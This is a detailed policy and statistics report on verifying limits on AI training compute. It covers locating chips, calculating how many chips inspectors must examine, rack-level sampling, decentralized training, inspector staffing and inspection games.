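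Satellite images cover places inspectors can't visit. The largest AI data centers need so much land, cooling and power equipment that a government would struggle to hide them. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for secret sites may work if the smallest one that matters has more than 50,000 chips. Smaller clusters can fit inside an ordinary industrial building. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public information to list more than 500 systems worldwide, and estimates that these are only 10–20% of those in existence. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

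Investigators can use supplier records to find chips wherever they are, but often cannot trace them all the way to the user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher on CSET's report on tracking chips, told Tavenner that a chip may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. In December 2026, US senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire writes that Huang could not or would not tell them. Megaspeed had reportedly continued to receive Nvidia chips from other companies after Nvidia put it on an internal "do not sell" list. Investigators can follow a few shipments more directly. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in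 His Export Control* (2025).

A whistleblower can reveal a site that leaves no trace in any record. A fair number of people will know about a hidden data center, because someone has to build and wire it, install the chips and run the training. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, and would add interviews with staff. But they can't say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A state can pick people it trusts and threaten their families, which most companies can't do.

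Location verification checks roughly where a chip is. In the ping-based version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within one thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. An operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, which shows that the right chip has answered. Scher and Thiergart warn that another chip can answer in its place if an attacker extracts the key.

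Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET assessed five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and the ping-based method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the ping-based method in any of them. Feldgoise still sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases.

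Pings are most useful to an inspector building a sampling frame when combined with a count from the factories. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining them with a central registry. The registry would show which chips exist, and the owner of any chip that did not respond would have to explain why. Without the registry, nobody would notice that a hidden chip had not responded. Pings are also too imprecise to distinguish a declared building from a secret one across the street. Tech Policy Press objects that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

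### How much computing power could stay hidden

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to control AI development jointly. The project's forecasters think the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips through such a search, while the remaining 1.5% could stay hidden, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in enormous data centers, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to many of the others. The forecasters call this part of their work very uncertain and say that team members had different intuitions about it.

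Smuggling under export controls gives some reason to doubt that so few chips would be missing from the list. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling to China, measured in computing power, is about 3% of the world total, twice the share that the forecasters expect to stay hidden. But American officials had to trace those chips without China's help. If both governments took part and could inspect each other's data centers, they should be able to find more.

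Whether a 1.5% gap is tolerable depends on the rule being enforced. In the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide. The forecasters calculate that the project would need more than a decade to develop AI that could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive advantage, so they regard the gap as acceptable for a deal that achieves its aims sooner than that. The same gap would be too large for enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because 500,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could finish a run of that size in about six days.

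In 90 days, the hidden chips could complete about 1.6×10^27 FLOP, close to Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large pretraining run. With that many chips missing from the national list, inspectors could guarantee detection only of runs too large for the hidden chips to complete alone. Inspectors could still enforce a lower limit at known data centers, but finding no violations there would not show that the country had kept to it.

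## Calculating how many chips to examine

Once the inspector has a complete list of chips and an estimate of the footprint, a short calculation gives the number of chips to examine.

### The basic formula

Let N be the number of chips on the list and d the number that took part in the forbidden run, so that b = d/N is the share that took part. Let q be the chance that examining one of those chips yields evidence. A chip drawn at random took part with probability b, so a single examination exposes the run with probability bq and fails to expose it with probability 1 − bq. If the inspector examines s chips, every examination fails with probability (1 − bq)^s. The detection probability p is the chance that at least one succeeds:

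p = 1 − (1 − bq)^s

Solving for s gives the sample size:

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − bq)

The inspector rounds the result up to a whole chip.

In the first estimate for the example facility, a run of 10^26 FLOP used about 14,300 of the 100,800 chips, so b is 0.142. If examining a chip from the run always exposes the run, q is 1. For a detection probability of 95%, the formula then gives log(0.05) / log(0.858) = 19.6, which rounds up to 20 chips. For 99% it gives 30.1, which rounds up to 31. Every 15 or so extra chips cut the chance of missing the run by a factor of ten, so 46 chips would be enough for 99.9%.

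The table repeats the calculation for other footprints, again with q = 1 and one round of inspection. The sample sizes are calculated from the unrounded footprints.

| Forbidden run | Chips used | Share | Sample for 95% | Sample for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 14,300 | 14% | 20 | 31 |
| The same at full utilisation | 5,700 | 5.7% | 52 | 79 |
| 10^26 FLOP, 40% utilisation, 360 days | 3,600 | 3.5% | 84 | 128 |
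| 10^26 FLOP, full utilisation, 8-bit numbers, 90 days | 2,900 | 2.8% | 105 | 161 |
| 10^25 FLOP, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 1,430 | 1.4% | 210 | 323 |
| 10^24 FLOP, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 143 | 0.14% | 2,111 | 3,244 |

The fourth row is the cautious 90-day plan, which requires examining 105 chips, about a thousandth of those in the facility. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips a year, one inspector could examine them in under six weeks. The same inspector would need more than two years to examine the chips in the last row, which is for the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

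When bq is small, the formula gives a sample of about 3/(bq) chips for a 95% chance of detection and about 4.6/(bq) for a 99% chance. The check of rack positions against the list used the same rule.

The formula assumes that the inspector draws chips one at a time from the whole list. Drawing whole servers or racks changes the calculation, because neighbouring chips often work on the same job.

### Drawing each chip only once

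The basic formula allows the same chip to come up twice, which a real inspector would avoid. If each chip can come up only once and q is 1, the exact chance of missing the run is

(N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − s + 1)/(N − s + 1)

The first factor is the chance that the first chip drawn was not used in the training run. Removing each such chip slightly raises the share of involved chips among those left, so the later factors get smaller. The exact calculation therefore never requires a larger sample than the basic formula does.

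At the example facility, the difference between the exact calculation and the basic formula is mostly too small to matter. Both give 20 chips for the first row of the table, and for the last row the exact calculation gives 2,089 instead of 2,111. At small sites, the exact calculation can reduce the sample by a slightly larger proportion. If a site has 100 chips and the run used 14 of them, the exact calculation gives 18 chips for a 95% chance of examining at least one that was used, and the basic formula gives 20.

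Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they check containers of uranium or plutonium for missing material. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency), which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, publishes its formula in its safeguards glossary. In this section's notation, with n for the sample and β for the accepted chance of missing (1 − p), it is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

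The formula comes from considering the involved items instead of the draws. A sample of n items misses any given involved item with probability 1 − n/N. If the d misses were independent, the sample would miss all d involved items with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

The IAEA calculates d by dividing the amount of material that a state would need to divert by the average amount per item, then rounding up. A chip inspector calculates the footprint in a similar way.

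The IAEA formula gives 22 chips for the first row of the table, two more than necessary, and 2,090 for the last row, one more than necessary. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr found that the exact method never saves more than three items in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards. They still recommend it where samples are expensive. Chip inspectors could use any of the three methods, since uncertainty about the footprint affects the sample size far more than the choice of method does.

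### Why the share matters more than the size of the site

The basic formula contains b but not N, the number of chips at the site. If a run used 14% of the chips, a sample of 20 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the site has 1,000 chips or ten million. Similarly, an opinion poll of a large country needs hardly more respondents than a poll of a small one.

A run of fixed size, though, uses a smaller share of the chips at a larger site. If the example facility doubled to 201,600 chips, the 14,300-chip run would use 7.1% of them, and the sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one of the run's chips would rise from 20 to 41. In both cases the inspector examines about one chip in 5,000. Shavit notes that in his results, too, the sample for a given run is a roughly fixed fraction of the chip stock.

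These calculations also assume that all the chips are equally fast. The IAEA similarly assumes that the items in a group contain equal amounts of nuclear material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary and a state empties as few items as possible. An operator whose chips vary in speed could do the equivalent by training only on the fastest.

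Suppose that half of the example facility's chips were H100s and the rest were the faster chips assumed so far. An inspector who used the average speed would expect the run to occupy 19,800 chips and would examine 14 chips to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If the operator used only the fast chips, the run would need 14,300 chips, and the inspector's actual chance of detecting it would be 88%.

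The inspector could plan for a run on the fastest chips, which brings the sample back to 20. Alternatively, the inspector could make each chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed. The probability that a draw selects a chip used in the run then equals the run's share of the site's total computing power, whichever chips the operator chose. With this method, 14 chips would be enough.

### Allowing for examinations that fail

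Examining a chip that took part in the run may not reveal the run. The chip must have recorded a snapshot after the run passed the limit, and the inspector must be able to read the log and recognise that the operator's explanation is false. If the first condition has a probability of 95% and the second 80%, the probability q that the examination succeeds is 76%. Shavit also counts finding a tampered chip as a success, which raises q if the operator tries to erase the evidence.

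The table shows the sample for 95% at two footprints.

| Chance that examining an involved chip yields evidence (q) | Run on 14,300 chips | Run on 2,900 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 105 |
| 95% | 21 | 110 |
| 80% | 25 | 131 |
| 50% | 41 | 210 |
| 25% | 84 | 422 |
| 10% | 210 | 1,056 |

Halving q roughly doubles the sample, just as halving the footprint does. An inspector who knows that examinations are moderately unreliable can therefore compensate by drawing more chips, but one who overestimates q will draw too few. If an inspector draws 20 chips assuming that examinations always work, the chance of finding the 14,300-chip run is only 77% if q is really 50%, and 25% if q is 10%.

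Runs that barely exceed the limit have a low q even if the examination is perfect. The run of 1.1×10^26 FLOP described earlier left an incriminating snapshot on about 59% of its chips, so the inspector would need to examine 35 chips for a 95% chance of detecting it. The run that was 1% over the limit left one on about 9% of its chips, so the inspector would need to examine 245 for the same chance.

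A larger sample only makes up for a low q if examinations fail independently. Random snapshot times satisfy this condition reasonably well, because one chip's failure to record a snapshot says little about another's. A flaw in the logging firmware does not, because an operator who knows how to exploit it can clean every chip in the run. If there is a probability e that the operator has such a method, the detection probability becomes

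p = (1 − e) × (1 − (1 − bq)^s)

With e at 10%, a sample of 20 chips has an 86% chance of detecting the 14,300-chip run, and no sample size can raise that chance above 90%. The IAEA glossary makes the same distinction for measurements, where repetition reduces random error but not systematic error. Beyond a few hundred chips, an inspector would probably gain more from testing the firmware for weaknesses than from drawing a larger sample. Larger samples also produce more false alarms.

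### Shavit's equation

Shavit's version of the formula calculates b and q from the size of the run and the rate at which chips record snapshots. C is the number of chips the operator owns and a is the number of operations each can perform in a day. H is the compute limit. Because Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, H is also the amount of computation that such a run performs after passing the limit. This incriminating part lasts T days. Each chip records f snapshots a day on average, and the inspector draws a new sample every T_m days. The number of chips in each sample must satisfy

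s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × T_m/T

H/(aT) is the footprint, so H/(aTC) is the share b. The next factor, q, is the chance that a chip records at least one snapshot in t days. Because snapshots come at random times, the chance that it records none is e^(−f × t), so q is 1 − e^(−f × t). At 0.1 snapshots a day for 30 days, q is 95%. The final factor, T_m/T, reduces the sample when a long run spans several rounds of inspection. If the run lasts exactly one round, that factor is 1 and the equation becomes the basic formula.

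A higher snapshot rate raises q but slows down legitimate work, because a chip has to pause to copy its weights and the others in the run may have to wait for it. Shavit therefore wants the lowest rate that still leaves a snapshot on most of the chips in a forbidden run. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a chip would pause about once a minute in a run on 14,300 chips. If the incriminating part of the run lasted 90 days, cutting the rate to one snapshot per chip every 90 days would lower q to 63% and raise the sample needed for a 95% chance of detection from 20 chips to 32. The pauses would then be about nine minutes apart, which seems worth the work of examining twelve more chips.

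Shavit proves that an operator cannot lower the detection probability by spreading the run over more chips for less time, even if snapshots are so infrequent that many of those chips never record one. The run needs the same number of chip-days however the operator divides them, so the expected number of snapshots stays the same, and spreading those snapshots over more chips makes it more likely that a sampled chip has one. For example, a run that would take 14,300 chips 90 days would take the whole facility just under 13 days. Only 72% of the chips would hold a snapshot, but because every chip took part, a sample of three would give a detection probability of more than 95%.

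The inequality sign in the main text is the right one to use, since a sample at least as large as the right-hand side achieves the desired probability. Shavit's appendix derives the same expression with the sign reversed, s ≤ …, and concludes that the inspector needs "no more than" that many chips. This is compatible with the main text if the appendix is giving an upper limit on the smallest adequate sample, but as a rule for choosing the sample size, the reversed inequality would allow the inspector to examine no chips.

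The appendix has two other slips. One line gives the probability of detection over several rounds as (1 − p_n) raised to the number of rounds, where p_n is the chance of missing the run in one round. That is the chance of detecting the run in every round. The next line correctly gives the chance of detecting it at least once, which is 1 − (p_n raised to the number of rounds). The appendix also first calculates q from the full length of the run, T, although a chip examined at the end of the first round has had only T_m days to record a snapshot. The final equation uses T_m, which is safer.

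### Checking Shavit's table

Shavit applies the equation to several past and projected training runs. He assumes a detection probability of 90%, runs of 30 days on H100s at full speed, and 0.1 snapshots a day. The table compares some of his results with the values the equation gives when the inspector also samples every 30 days. PaLM is a language model that Google trained in 2022. The last two rows are projections for models with 280 billion and one trillion weights.

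| Run | FLOP | H100s needed for 30 days | Samples a year from 1,000 chips: Shavit's table | From the equation | Samples a year from 100,000 chips: Shavit's table | From the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14×10^23 | 121 | 243 | 229 | 24,300 | 24,300 |
| PaLM | 2.56×10^24 | 988 | 29 | 10 | 2,980 | 2,970 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9×10^24 | 3,820 | 7 | No solution | 771 | 758 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27×10^26 | 49,000 | – | No solution | 60 | 45 |

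The two sets of numbers agree when the run uses a small share of the chips but diverge as that share grows. Shavit's figures seem to come from a linear approximation, which replaces −log(1 − bq), in natural logarithms, with bq. The approximation is accurate when bq is small, but for the trillion-weight model at a site with 100,000 chips, bq is 0.47 and −log(1 − bq) is 0.63, which makes the sample about a third too large. The same approximation also reproduces Shavit's other figures.

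The figure of 7 samples for Chinchilla-280B at a site with 1,000 chips assumes that the run finishes in 30 days. That would take 3,820 H100s, almost four times as many as the operator has. With 1,000 chips the run would last at least 115 days, so calculating the number of samples requires a longer T.

These errors do little harm in practice. The approximation always overstates the sample size, so an inspector who relied on Shavit's table would examine more chips than necessary. Inspectors also have to examine a whole number of chips in each round, which narrows the gap. The trillion-weight run requires 3.7 chips a round, so an inspector would examine four, or about 49 a year.

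### How many inspectors the world would need

Shavit also estimates the staff needed to look for runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. He assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90% chance of finding a run within 30 days after it finishes. This would require about 232,000 chip examinations a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, about 232 inspectors would be needed, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

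When the interval between inspections equals the length of the run, the equation simplifies for small shares:

examinations a year ≈ 840 × (total operations a day of all the chips) / (H × q)

The figure of 840 is 365 × 2.3, where 2.3 is −ln(0.1) for the 90% detection probability. The number of chips affects the estimate only through their combined computing power, so the estimate is easy to update. Shavit's ten million chips had the computing power of 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, which would bring the total to roughly 52 million by the end of 2026.

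| World stock, in H100-equivalents | Examinations a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Shavit's assumption) | 232,000 | 232 |
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 154,000 | 154 |
| 52 million (end of 2026, projected) | 401,000 | 401 |
| 135 million (end of 2027, if growth continues at 2.6-fold) | 1,040,000 | 1,040 |

A workforce of 401 is modest for an international agency, but it would have to grow as fast as the world's computing power. The choice of limit changes the number of inspectors even more. With the 2026 stock, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would require about 40 inspectors and a limit of 10^24 about 4,000. If lawmakers cut the limit to a sixth of its value each year to keep up with better algorithms, as Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies, the number of inspectors would rise about sixteenfold a year.

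The estimate of the world's chips is uncertain, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges that typically span a factor of two for individual chip types. It leaves out smaller manufacturers and does not subtract retired chips.

The rate of 1,000 examinations a year is a weaker assumption. It allows about two hours for each chip over a normal working year, and nobody can test this rate until chips with the necessary logs exist. If each examination took a full day, the 2026 figure would be about 1,600 inspectors. Shavit's number also covers only examining chips, and an agency would need more people to maintain the chip directory and test the operators' training transcripts.

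Baker separately estimated the number of chips to examine, using a formula like Shavit's. He assumed a deliberately high world stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that required 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. With a stock of 20.2 million chips, the same formula gives only about 460 to 4,650. The result is far below Shavit's because Baker looked for much larger runs. In a year, 10,000 H100s at full speed would perform about 3×10^26 FLOP.

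Baker compared the 401,000 chip examinations with the IAEA's nuclear inspections. By his figures, the IAEA examines about 25,000 seals a year, plus perhaps 140,000 other items if inspectors examine 250 at each facility they visit. The chip examinations would be about two and a half times that total. Baker considered a workload of this order manageable because states already accept a similar one for nuclear energy, which is a much smaller part of the world economy than AI would be if it used billions of chips.

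Operators would also lose some computing time. Baker assumes, for a rough calculation, that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, the example facility would lose the equivalent of about two and a half hours of its full output if inspectors examined the cautious sample of 105 chips.

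## Choosing whether to draw chips, servers or racks

Once an inspector has examined one chip in a rack, examining more chips there may add almost no information, because a training run tends to fill whole racks. Inspectors will still be tempted to examine several chips in a rack they have already opened, instead of drawing each chip separately from the whole list.

### How a data center arranges its chips

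NVIDIA (2025) publishes a reference design for clusters of 72-chip racks like those in the example facility. Each server is a thin tray holding four chips, and a rack holds 18 trays. Switches inside the rack connect each chip to all the others at 900 gigabytes a second each way. Each chip's link to other racks carries 50 gigabytes a second each way, one-eighteenth as much. Eight racks form a "scalable unit" of 576 chips, and operators build larger clusters by adding units and further layers of switches. The example facility would contain 175 units.

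The 72 fast-linked chips can be in one rack or, in another version NVIDIA describes, spread over two. A job can also use only part of a rack. NVIDIA notes that each tray in the newer GB300 racks can work as an independent server.

### How a training run divides a model

Developers divide a model so that the heaviest traffic stays on the fastest links. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks (experts) and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Different chips hold different experts and have to exchange data constantly. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes splitting the experts across 64 chips, which fit inside one 72-chip rack. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the developers' software could spread a group of chips like this over several racks without warning, and that keeping each group in one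 rack made the whole process 20% faster.

Other groups of chips hold copies of the same pieces. Each group works on different examples, and the groups then average their changes to the weights to keep the copies identical. This averaging takes less traffic, so the slower links between racks can carry it. If one copy of the model fills one rack, the run on 14,300 chips trains 199 copies at once. If a model is too large for one rack, developers can put its early layers in one rack and its later layers in the next.

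An operator therefore has good reason to assign whole racks to a training run. Nearly every chip in those racks will hold part of the model, and no chip elsewhere will.

### Why chips from the same rack add little

Suppose the run fills 199 of the 1,400 racks. An inspector who examines 20 chips from one random rack has only a 14% chance of detecting the run, because either all of those chips took part or none did. Examining one chip from each of 20 random racks raises the chance to 95%. The table compares ways of choosing 20 chips, assuming that examining any chip from the run always exposes the run. The last column is for a run that the operator has instead spread evenly, using about ten chips in every rack.

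| Plan for 20 chips | Run fills 199 racks | Run uses about ten chips in every rack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from 1 rack | 14% | 97% |
| 10 from each of 2 racks | 26% | 96% |
| 4 from each of 5 racks | 54% | 96% |
| 2 from each of 10 racks | 78% | 95% |
| 1 from each of 20 racks | 95% | 95% |

Statisticians call it cluster sampling when they draw groups and then examine several items in each. They measure the information lost with the design effect:

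design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of chips examined in each rack, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the chips in a rack are. ρ is 1 if the run used all or none of the chips in each rack, and about 0 if chips in the same rack are no more alike than chips from different racks. Dividing the total number of chips examined by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent draws. If 20 chips come from one rack and ρ = 1, the design effect is 20, so they count as one independent draw.

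If the operator used half the chips in each of about 400 racks, ρ would be 0.41. Taking four chips from each of five racks would then have a design effect of 2.2, so the 20 chips would be worth about nine independent draws and the detection probability would be about 75%. An exact calculation gives 79%. The 75% figure is approximate because the design effect is defined for the error in estimating a share, and here it is used to estimate the chance of finding at least one involved chip.

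### Why one chip per rack is safe

An inspector who takes one chip from each rack drawn doesn't need to know how the operator arranged the run. Let R be the number of racks and x₁, x₂ and so on the share of each rack's chips that took part. If the inspector picks a rack at random and then a chip at random inside it, the chance that the chip took part is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_R) / R

When all racks are the same size, this average equals b, the run's share of all the chips. The operator can change the individual terms but not their average, so the basic formula for the sample size still holds. For example, if the run uses only 64 chips in each rack, it occupies 224 racks instead of 199. The inspector is then more likely to pick one of its racks but less likely to pick an involved chip inside it, and the overall chance of picking an involved chip is still 14% per draw. Never drawing the same rack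 twice can only improve the inspector's chances.

If racks differ in size, this method selects chips in small racks too often, and the operator could hide the run in the large ones. The inspector can correct for this by making each rack's chance of selection proportional to the number of chips in it.

An ordinary random sample from the full list usually takes no more than one chip from any rack anyway. Twenty chips drawn from 100,800 will come from 20 different racks about 87% of the time. The inspector mainly has to avoid replacing distant chips with more convenient ones near chips already drawn, and then counting the replacements as independent draws.

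### When to examine more than one chip in a rack

To reach a single chip, the inspector has to pull out a tray of four. Shavit notes that servers are generally easy to remove, and that an operator could take out sensitive parts such as storage before sending a server to a neutral site. Examining the tray's other three chips as well would let the inspector open fewer racks, but only if examinations sometimes fail. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that examinations fail half the time, independently of each other, and that the run fills whole racks. Each plan in the table gives a 95% chance of detection.

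| Chips examined per rack | Racks opened | Chips examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 27 | 54 |
| 4 | 21 | 84 |

Examining two chips per rack instead of one means opening 14 fewer racks but examining 13 more chips, so it is worthwhile if opening a rack is about as burdensome as examining a chip. Going from two to four is worthwhile only if opening a rack is more burdensome than five examinations. An examination takes about two hours at Shavit's rate, while walking to another rack takes minutes, so whether extra chips are worthwhile depends mostly on how much opening each rack disrupts the operator's work.

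In conventional training, the chips wait for each other at every step, so removing one tray can stall thousands of chips. Operators already cope with such interruptions. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, when it trained a model on 16,384 GPUs (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Removing 20 trays at once would probably force each affected job to restart once, and would take 80 chips out of service. Removing 20 whole racks would take out 1,440.

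Sampling chips from only one part of the building saves time but can make a large training run much easier to miss. If the example facility had seven halls of 200 racks, the whole run could fit in one of them. An inspector who drew all 20 chips from one random hall would have only about a one in seven chance of detecting it.

### Spreading the sample over halls and chip types

The inspector can guarantee that the sample covers every hall by stratifying it, which means dividing the list of chips by hall and drawing a fixed number from each. Three chips from each of the seven halls make a sample of 21. If the operator spread the run evenly over the halls, the detection probability is 96%, the same as for 21 chips drawn from the whole list. If the run fills one hall, detection is almost certain. However the operator arranges the run, a stratified sample is at least as likely to detect it as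 one of the same size drawn from the whole list, as long as each hall's share of the sample matches its share of the chips.

Taking every 70th rack from a random starting point also spreads the sample well, but an operator who knows the spacing can defeat it. If the run uses the same ten adjacent positions in every block of 70 racks, the inspector will miss all of them six times out of seven. Drawing one rack at random from each block of 70 gives the same coverage without this weakness.

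Stratifying by chip type is useful where chips differ in speed. Each type's share of the sample should match its share of the site's computing power, for the reasons given in the sample-size calculation. The inspector shouldn't assume that a run uses only one type. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training runs at Google that mixed two generations of chips running at different speeds and matched the performance of runs on a single type.

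### What the cabling reveals

An inspector can estimate how many chips could train together at full speed by tracing the network cables. For a cluster of 4,608 chips in eight-chip servers, NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* lists 4,608 cables between the servers and the first layer of switches, and another 4,608 between the first and second layers. Equal numbers suggest that the second layer can carry all the traffic the servers send. Far fewer cables to the second layer would create a bottleneck between groups of servers.

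Sparse cabling can support an operator's claim not to have trained large models. If the largest well-connected group at the example facility had 1,152 chips, a conventional run of 10^26 FLOP on that group would take about three years. Dense cabling is much weaker evidence that the operator did train large models, since an operator might install it for permitted training or to keep the cluster flexible.

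The cables also show only how the chips are connected on the day of the visit. Shavit suggests that chips exempt from logging could have restricted connections, but leaves open how an inspector would later confirm what those connections had been. Software might partly solve this. The developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra assigned work using an identifier read from each chip and shared by every chip in the same fast-linked group. An inspector could use such identifiers to map the groups, and might learn about earlier arrangements if the chips' logs recorded the identifiers over time. But the identifiers cover only the fastest links, so they would not show how the groups were connected to each other.

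Even a reliable history of the network would not rule out a training run over slow links. Ansari cites a warning that restricting network equipment has "increasingly questionable" value, because large-scale training can now work with a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips.

### Training over slow links

Conventional training combines the groups' changes to the weights after every step. In a method called DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging results. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that groups can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cuts the bandwidth they need by a factor of 500.

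In Google's newer version, groups of chips also don't have to wait for each other. Its developers trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight groups of chips across the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that this was about as fast as training with all the groups in one data center, while conventional training across the same distances was 10 to 20 times slower. The developers call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a large conventional project would reserve more bandwidth in advance. In other tests, on models with up to 9 billion weights, the new method produced models as good as conventionally trained ones.

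Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest models overall. Large companies can more easily spread a run across sites because they can build dedicated links between them. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers first.

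Scattering a run also wastes computation. Epoch AI estimates that splitting a run across eight groups instead of one is like losing a third of the training compute, and that a run over 10,000 groups might need six times as much computation for the same result. In Rahman's model, the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much over ordinary internet connections as in a single cluster.

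Within one facility, this waste helps the inspector. If splitting the run into eight loosely connected groups takes 1.5 times as many chips, the run uses 21,400 chips instead of 14,300, and the sample needed for a 95% chance of detection falls from 20 chips to 13. If the operator spread those 21,400 chips over eight facilities, each as large as the first, the inspector would need to sample 112 chips in total for the same chance of detection.

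Whether all the chips are on the inspector's lists depends partly on who owns them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes runs across several clusters from runs that a community carries out on pooled machines. An inspector could cover the clusters by sampling all the operator's sites, but volunteers' machines would probably not be on any list. Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will gather frontier-scale computing power this decade. Scher and Thiergart are more worried about small clusters in general. They warn that even modest progress in pooling them could force inspectors to monitor many more sites, and much more intrusively.

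### Sampling the best-connected chips more heavily

Since slow links make training less efficient, an inspector might concentrate on the chips with the best connections. The right weighting depends on how many more chips a run needs when it uses slow links. Suppose half of the example facility's racks have fast connections to each other and the rest have slow ones, and that a run in the slow half needs 1.5 times as many chips. The inspector should then make each chip in the fast half 1.5 times as likely to be drawn as each chip in the slow half. This gives a 95% chance of detecting the run with 17 chips, wherever the operator puts it, compared with 20 chips if all are equally likely to be drawn.

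Unequal weighting saves only three chips, and misjudging the penalty can make the sample much less likely to detect a run. If the inspector assumed that slow links multiplied the footprint by ten, only about one draw in eleven would come from the slow half. An operator who learned of this would put the run there, and the same 17 chips would have only a 49% chance of detecting it. Training over slow links is also getting more efficient, so a weighting that is right today will soon favour the fast half too much. Unless inspectors have good recent measurements of the penalty, they should probably weight both halves equally and examine the three extra chips.

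## Deciding when and where to inspect an operator who adapts

The sample-size formula treats the forbidden run as fixed, but an operator decides when, where and how fast to train after seeing how inspectors behave. If inspectors visit only the largest sites, for example, the operator can train at a smaller one. Inspectors therefore need a plan that still works when the operator knows it.

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. Dresher analysed an early one at the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a nuclear test ban. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the inspecting side would have had to decide which tremors to investigate with its few visits. Researchers have since applied such models to auditing, insurance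 and environmental monitoring, according to *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002).

### Why both sides act at random

In the simplest inspection game, the inspector either visits or stays away, and the operator either complies or cheats. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. The payoffs below are invented, and a visit always exposes cheating.

| | Operator complies | Operator cheats |
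|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Inspector −1, operator 0 | Inspector −6, operator −40 |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, operator 0 | Inspector −20, operator +10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always visits, the operator complies, and the visits waste money. If the inspector then stops visiting, the operator cheats, which makes visits worthwhile again.

The solution is for each side to choose at random, with probabilities the other side can't exploit. If the inspector visits with probability x, the operator gains 10(1 − x) − 40x on average by cheating. This is zero when x is 20%. If the operator cheats with probability y, the inspector loses (1 − y) + 6y on average by visiting and 20y by staying away. These are equal when y is 1/15, or about 7%, and the inspector then loses 1.33 on average.

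If the penalty doubles to 80, the inspector visits only 11% of the time, but the operator's cheating rate, y, stays at 7% because it depends only on the inspector's payoffs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies a similar game to AI models that audit other models, calls this the "paradox of penalties". Halving the cost of an unnecessary visit, however, lowers y to about 3%.

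### Announcing the plan in advance

The inspector can do much better by announcing the probability of a visit and sticking to it, as Maschler (1966) analysed in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. The operator has no similar option, because it has promised to comply and so can't openly threaten to cheat.

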